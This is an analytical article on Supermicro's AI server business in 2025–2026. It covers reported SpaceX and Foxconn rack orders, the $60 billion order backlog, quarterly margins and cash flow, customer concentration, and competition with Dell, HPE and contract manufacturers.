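Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the payback period for the AI infrastructure at less than a month. That calculation uses a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, from an earlier draft of the prospectus. This cost almost certainly excludes the servers. At 130 kW per rack, $4 million racks would cost about $31 million per megawatt, more than ten times the building cost.

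Efficient racks reduce the electricity and water a site needs, but the site still has to get both from somewhere. Based on Latif and colleagues' stress test, the first 12,500 servers would draw about 87 MW. They would also use about 2.5 million liters of water a day if the site evaporated water at the median rate Zhang and colleagues calculate. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of 155 MW for the whole site, slightly more than the 150 MW the Tennessee Valley Authority had approved. xAI also ran gas turbines in Memphis. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organization NAACP, gave notice that it would sue xAI for running them without the required air permits. The county health department approved 15 turbines the following month, but that doesn't establish where the dispute stands legally in December 2026. Demand for power has grown since the approval,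 and Morales reports that SpaceXAI is building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring its systems fully online.

### The Foxconn report and Supermicro's $60 billion

In July 2026 Taiwan's *Economic Daily News* reported that SpaceX had ordered about 13,000 GB300 racks and that Foxconn, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, would build at least some of them. At 72 GPUs and $4 million per rack, the order would total about 936,000 GPUs and $52 billion. Saleem says deliveries would run from the last quarter of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027. He adds that Foxconn's share was unclear and that SpaceX might divide the racks among several assemblers.

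Musk replied "This is fake news" to an X user who had shared the report, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Denies Report Claiming Foxconn Won $52 Billion SpaceX AI Server*. Hsiao (2026) also reported the denial in *Musk brands US$52 billion SpaceX-Foxconn Nvidia server order 'fake news'*. The reply doesn't make clear whether Musk was rejecting the whole order, its size or Foxconn's part in it.

The 660,000 GPUs in Morales's report would fill about 9,200 NVL72 racks. Capital spending in SpaceX's AI business was $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $12.7 billion in all of 2025, according to its prospectus. In October, Tu (2026) reported in *SpaceX's AI spending surge opens doors to direct orders for Taiwan ODMs* that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in financing commitments for GPUs and equipment. Tu thought the spending could lead to more direct orders for Foxconn, Quanta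 and Wistron. Spending on this scale makes a large order believable, but it doesn't confirm that Foxconn received one.

Supermicro says it received more than $60 billion of new orders in the quarter that ended on 30 June 2026, well above its sales for the whole fiscal year. The buyers are less well established. *Supermicro's record US$60 billion orders, tied to SpaceX, overshadow soft revenue* (Hsiao, 2026) links the orders to SpaceX and describes SpaceX as the leader of a new group of cloud companies buying AI racks.

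The timing fits, because SpaceX was preparing to raise about $75 billion by selling shares in June. It had also bought Supermicro's machines before. But Supermicro has not confirmed the link. On the August call, an analyst asked how concentrated the new orders were among customers. Liang did not address that and instead said about 70% of the orders were for "pure AI". When asked about payment terms, David Weigand, the chief financial officer, said the backlog included both new and existing customers.

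By a rough calculation, SpaceX is unlikely to account for all of the $60 billion. Seventy percent of that is $42 billion, enough for about 10,500 GB300 racks at $4 million each. That is more racks than SpaceXAI would need for the 660,000 GPUs it was due to add in 2026, even if Dell and Foxconn supplied none. SpaceX could still be the largest buyer, particularly if its orders extend well into 2027 or include newer, more expensive racks.

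Some of the orders are now turning into sales. Supermicro's revenue rose from $11.1 billion in the June quarter to $19.9 billion in the September quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026). Part of that increase came from deliveries that customers had postponed because their power, cooling or networks weren't ready, so we can't tell from it how much SpaceX bought.

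## How Supermicro competes with Dell, HPE and contract manufacturers

Supermicro competes with both server brands and contract manufacturers. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Cisco sell servers under their own names, usually with support, to businesses of many sizes. Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn build machines for very large buyers or for other brands. Medici List's profile of Supermicro names all seven as rivals. Supermicro sells ordinary servers to businesses and whole halls of racks to AI companies, and its profit margin is much lower on sales to AI companies.

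### How a server maker wins a large contract

To compete for AI server orders, a company first needs GPUs. One supplier accounted for 64.4% of Supermicro's purchases in fiscal 2025, according to a company filing quoted by PolicyRisk. Supermicro didn't name the supplier in the filing, but Nvidia is the obvious candidate. A server maker this dependent on one supplier can lose an order because it has too few chips, even if its racks are good. In November 2026, Supermicro's managers told investors that demand exceeded the supply of key components, including GPUs, according to AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings*.

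Faster delivery can be worth more to a buyer than a small discount. At the rate Google reportedly pays SpaceX, an NVL72 rack brings in about $600,000 a month. A buyer who gets a $4 million rack running one month sooner therefore gains 15% of its price in rent, before running costs. Supermicro's managers say they have cut inventory and production time from about 100 days to 74 over three quarters and are aiming for 50.

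Large buyers also want to know that Supermicro can build racks fast enough. In November 2025 the company was "on track" to make 6,000 racks a month, 3,000 of them liquid-cooled, by June 2026, according to AllMind's *SMCI Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. In August 2026, after that date had passed, Liang said in Supermicro's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* that the company was on track to exceed those numbers. By November the target was more than 8,000 racks a month, over 4,000 of them liquid-cooled, by December. These figures are all forecasts of production capacity, and Supermicro doesn't publish how many racks it ships.

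Electricity limits the factories too, because a maker has to run a rack at full load to test it. Supermicro had 52 MW available in November 2025. If it used all of that to test 250 kW racks, it could run 208 at once. At 3,000 racks a month, that would allow about two days of testing per rack.

Supermicro's factories probably have spare capacity. AI products brought in about $14 billion in the September 2026 quarter, enough to pay for about 3,500 racks at $4 million each. At 3,000 liquid-cooled racks a month, the factories would produce 9,000 in a quarter. Many racks cost less than $4 million, so the actual number sold was probably higher than 3,500. But Supermicro's managers also said that component supply and customers' unfinished buildings, rather than its own manufacturing capacity, were holding back sales.

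Payment terms matter when one order costs billions. Supermicro usually gives customers 30 to 60 days to pay, and sometimes longer, according to its *Q2 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026). Longer terms help a young cloud company, which can start renting out the GPUs before paying for them, but the server maker has to fund the order until the customer pays.

Installation and repair services also matter to buyers, especially those with few engineers of their own. These services bring in little revenue so far. In the December 2025 quarter, Supermicro's revenue from all services and software was $140 million, or 1.1% of sales.

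### Why large orders can bring little profit

Supermicro's gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the goods, has swung widely over the past five quarters:

| Quarter ending | Sales | Gross margin | Gross profit | Cash from operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $5.0 billion | 9.3% | $0.47 billion | −$0.92 billion |
| December 2025 | $12.7 billion | 6.3% | $0.80 billion | −$0.02 billion |
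| March 2026 | $10.2 billion | 9.9% | $1.02 billion | −$6.6 billion |
| June 2026 | $11.1 billion | 17.5% | $1.94 billion | +$0.75 billion |
| September 2026 | $19.9 billion | 12.7% | $2.5 billion | −$0.43 billion |

These are Supermicro's unaudited results. In August, the company warned that a board review of transactions related to export controls could change its forecasts and past results.

Supermicro's sales were $7.0 billion higher in the December 2025 quarter than a year earlier, but its gross profit rose by only $129 million (Supermicro, 2026). The company kept less than two cents of each extra dollar of sales, before paying for research, sales staff and offices.

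Most of the price of a GPU rack covers parts that the server maker buys from other companies. At a 6.3% gross margin, a $4 million rack leaves $252,000 of gross profit. A 3% discount would cut that by $120,000, or nearly half. Large buyers can get such discounts because several companies compete for the order. Liang told analysts in August that margins on GPUs sold in high volume are "usually much lower" than on ordinary servers and storage, according to the transcript published by Forecaster.

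In the June 2026 quarter, Supermicro's gross margin was more than twice the 8.2 to 8.4% it had forecast. Sales to businesses and resellers nearly doubled from the previous quarter, to $5.6 billion, while sales to large data centers and equipment brands fell by 26% to $5.5 billion. Weigand attributed about three quarters of the margin improvement since March to the mix of customers and products, including the delay of several contracts to the following quarter. He attributed the rest to lower tariff costs and smaller inventory write-downs.

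The delayed contracts raised the margin by taking low-profit sales out of the quarter, but they explain only part of the jump. About $2.3 billion of the September quarter's sales came from deliveries that customers had scheduled for earlier periods. Even if all of those sales had fallen in the June quarter and earned no profit, the June margin would still have been about 14.5%, well above the previous quarter's 9.9%. The surge in business customers and savings that may not recur therefore mattered more. Weigand described the inventory result as nonrecurring and the tariff saving as perhaps a one-time benefit.

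Large data center customers returned in the September quarter, and sales to them reached $14.7 billion. Supermicro's gross margin fell to 12.7%, still above its forecast of 10.4 to 10.8% and twice the margin of the December quarter.

Supermicro doesn't publish profits for each group of customers. If each group's gross margin was the same in the June and September quarters, the company's totals imply margins of roughly 26% on sales to businesses and 8% on sales to large data centers. At those margins, gross profit in the March quarter would have been almost $1.4 billion, but it was $1.02 billion. Prices or costs must therefore have improved since then, and some of the recent gain may be temporary.

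Supermicro forecasts fiscal 2027 sales of $72–82 billion, according to secwatch.observer, up from the $65–72 billion it expected in August. It also expects a gross margin of 11.8–12.2%, with a lower margin in the second half as AI racks become a larger share of sales. At the midpoints of both ranges, gross profit would be about $9.2 billion, more than double the $4.2 billion of fiscal 2026.

Supermicro's full-year sales forecast looks cautious. The company expects sales of about $20.5 billion in the December 2026 quarter, which would bring the first half of the fiscal year to roughly $40 billion. The midpoint of its full-year forecast implies less than $37 billion for the second half, even though management says it assumes underlying demand will keep growing. Liang cited component shortages and the wider economy as reasons for caution.

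### One customer and the cash behind its order

A single unnamed customer accounted for 62.6% of Supermicro's sales, or about $7.9 billion, in the December 2025 quarter, the company's second fiscal quarter. The same customer made up 45.1% of sales over the six months to December, or about $8.0 billion, so it bought almost nothing in the September quarter.

The customer was mostly buying for the United States. Supermicro shipped only $1.8 billion to all other countries in the December quarter, so at least $6 billion of this customer's purchases must have gone to American sites. The buyer could be xAI or one of many other AI and cloud companies, and Supermicro's disclosures don't identify it.

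Dependence on a few large customers is fairly new for Supermicro. According to Medici List, no customer reached 10% of sales in fiscal 2023, one did in 2024 and four did in 2025. In fiscal 2026, one large data center customer provided 28% of sales. The number of customers spending more than $1 billion a year also grew, from four in 2025 to nine in 2026.

The December order shows how a profitable sale can still drain cash. At the end of that month, the largest customer owed Supermicro about $7.9 billion, roughly as much as it had bought during the quarter. Supermicro owed its suppliers $13.8 billion, up from $1.3 billion six months earlier. The suppliers were financing much of the work, and their bills were about to fall due.

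In the next quarter, Supermicro's operations used $6.6 billion in cash. Its cash fell from $4.1 billion to $1.3 billion, and its debt rose from $4.9 billion to $8.8 billion. Paying suppliers was probably the main cause of the outflow. Supermicro's figures for how quickly it pays and collects imply that the amount it owed suppliers fell by around $10 billion between December and the end of March. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed the outflow to growing inventory and unpaid customer bills, but inventory grew by only about $0.5 billion in those three months, and Supermicro's figures imply that customers owed it less at the end of March than in December.

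Supermicro raised $5.6 billion after expenses in June 2026, mainly to finance the new orders. Of this, $1.4 billion came from ordinary shares and $4.2 billion from preferred shares, which pay a fixed 7% dividend, about $75 million a quarter, until they convert into ordinary shares in June 2029. Existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company after the conversion.

Much of the cash is in parts and unfinished machines. Inventory reached $12.9 billion at the end of June, up from $4.7 billion a year earlier. Supermicro needs this inventory to deliver quickly, but GPUs lose value when a new generation arrives, and customers whose buildings are delayed may take their racks late. Weigand said the company tries to get purchase orders that customers can't cancel and to buy parts to match its shipping schedule. It wrote down $188 million of inventory in fiscal 2026, equal to more than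 4% of its gross profit.

Further growth may require more borrowing. In August Liang thought the company had enough cash for sales of $65–72 billion but might need more at $80 billion or more. Its sales forecast now goes up to $82 billion. Management said in November that it had no plans to sell more shares but would consider borrowing. The company can also sell up to about $1.8 billion of unpaid customer bills to a group of banks.

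### Dell, HPE and the contract manufacturers

Dell is much larger than Supermicro, but their AI businesses are similar in size. In its fiscal year to January 2026, Dell reported about $64 billion in AI server orders, about $25 billion in shipments and a backlog of $43 billion. Supermicro's total sales in calendar 2025, nearly the same period, were about $28 billion.

Dell's and Supermicro's AI figures don't cover exactly the same products. Dell reports AI-optimized servers as a category, while Supermicro's AI percentage includes some machines built around ordinary processors. In August, Liang put "pure AI" at 60 to 70% of expected sales, with another 10 to 20% from processor-based and smaller local systems. Supermicro's $60 billion of new orders in the June quarter also included products outside AI, so that total isn't directly comparable with Dell's AI orders.

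Dell can also claim to deliver new systems quickly. In July 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave announced that it was the first to install Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, in racks that Dell built. Supermicro says it was among the first to ship the newer Vera Rubin version.

HPE's strength in cooling comes from supercomputers. It bought the supercomputer maker Cray in 2019 and later built Frontier and El Capitan, two liquid-cooled machines at American national laboratories. Supermicro therefore can't claim that its large rivals are new to liquid cooling. But a national laboratory buys one custom machine after years of planning, whereas an AI company may want thousands of nearly identical racks within months.

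In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that HPE had also won a contract worth more than $1 billion to supply AI servers to X, Musk's social network. That deal and Dell's part in Colossus suggest that Musk's companies choose a supplier for each order, and that Supermicro's early work in Memphis does not give it an exclusive position.

Contract manufacturers compete mainly for orders from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. These companies have engineers who design servers and data centers, and technicians who repair them. They can negotiate with chip designers themselves and pay a manufacturer to assemble the machines. If they bought from a brand, they would also pay for sales staff, a product catalog and support that duplicate what they already have. Hyperscalers also order enough to keep a production line busy, so a manufacturer can accept a thin margin on each rack.

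Supermicro is better placed with neoclouds, newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs but have smaller engineering teams. The risk is that these customers grow and start buying as hyperscalers do. Citi analyst Asiya Merchant raised this concern in August, asking whether large customers were going directly to contract manufacturers. Liang replied that Supermicro both sells under its own brand and manufactures for large data centers.

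The September results give his view some support, because sales to large data centers and equipment brands were more than four times those of a year earlier. They are weaker evidence of future contracts, since customers had placed many of those orders months before.

Supermicro's share of the liquid-cooling market is hard to establish. In August, Liang was asked how much of the company's revenue came from liquid-cooled systems. He gave no percentage, but said that in 2024 Supermicro had shipped "I guess, 80% plus" of the liquid cooling on the market. That figure is a chief executive's guess about his own company and is two years old, and several competitors have since begun shipping liquid-cooled racks in volume.

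### Are the suppliers interchangeable?

Nvidia's standard racks make it easier for a buyer to switch suppliers, because any two makers of an NVL72 rack sell nearly the same computer. The buyer can compare them on price and delivery date, and software written for one maker's rack should run on the other's. Nehal Chokshi, an analyst at Northland Capital Markets, made a similar point to Liang in August, saying that Nvidia now designs full systems and Supermicro's role is to help customers adapt them.

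Liang answered that Supermicro still adds value by getting new chips to market sooner, building them well and helping customers get the whole data center running. "It's kind of buy and work together," he said. His argument about speed is reasonable, given what a month of rent is worth. But Supermicro has to win this advantage again with each generation, and Nvidia can weaken it by giving several makers the same design and enough chips at the same time.

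The DCBBS package could be a more lasting advantage. A customer that gets its racks, pumps, cooling towers and management software from one company would have more trouble replacing that company than a customer that buys only racks. Liang presents the June quarter's delays as a reason to buy the package. DCBBS can help a customer whose cooling or network is late, but it can't provide a grid connection. Supermicro's own managers list land, power and finished buildings as the main limits on construction across the industry.

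There is still little financial evidence for DCBBS. In August, KeyBanc analyst Brandon Nispel reminded Liang that Supermicro had expected the package to provide about 20% of gross profit, and asked what it had contributed. Liang gave no figure for the year and said 20% "should be not far away". In fiscal 2026, 20% of gross profit would have been about $850 million.

Supermicro's margins have been higher since June, but much of the improvement came from selling more ordinary servers and storage to businesses, so it doesn't prove that customers pay extra for the company's racks. The September quarter is better evidence, because large data centers accounted for three quarters of sales and the margin was still 12.7%. If Supermicro can hold that level while AI racks make up most of its business, it will be harder to argue that buyers see its racks as interchangeable with competitors' racks.

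Supermicro is also reducing its dependence on Nvidia's designs. It has launched products for AMD's Helios rack and is developing systems around a new Arm processor for AI. Chokshi suggested that the Arm platform might leave Supermicro more of the system to design. That would give it more ways to set its products apart, if customers want those chips in large numbers.
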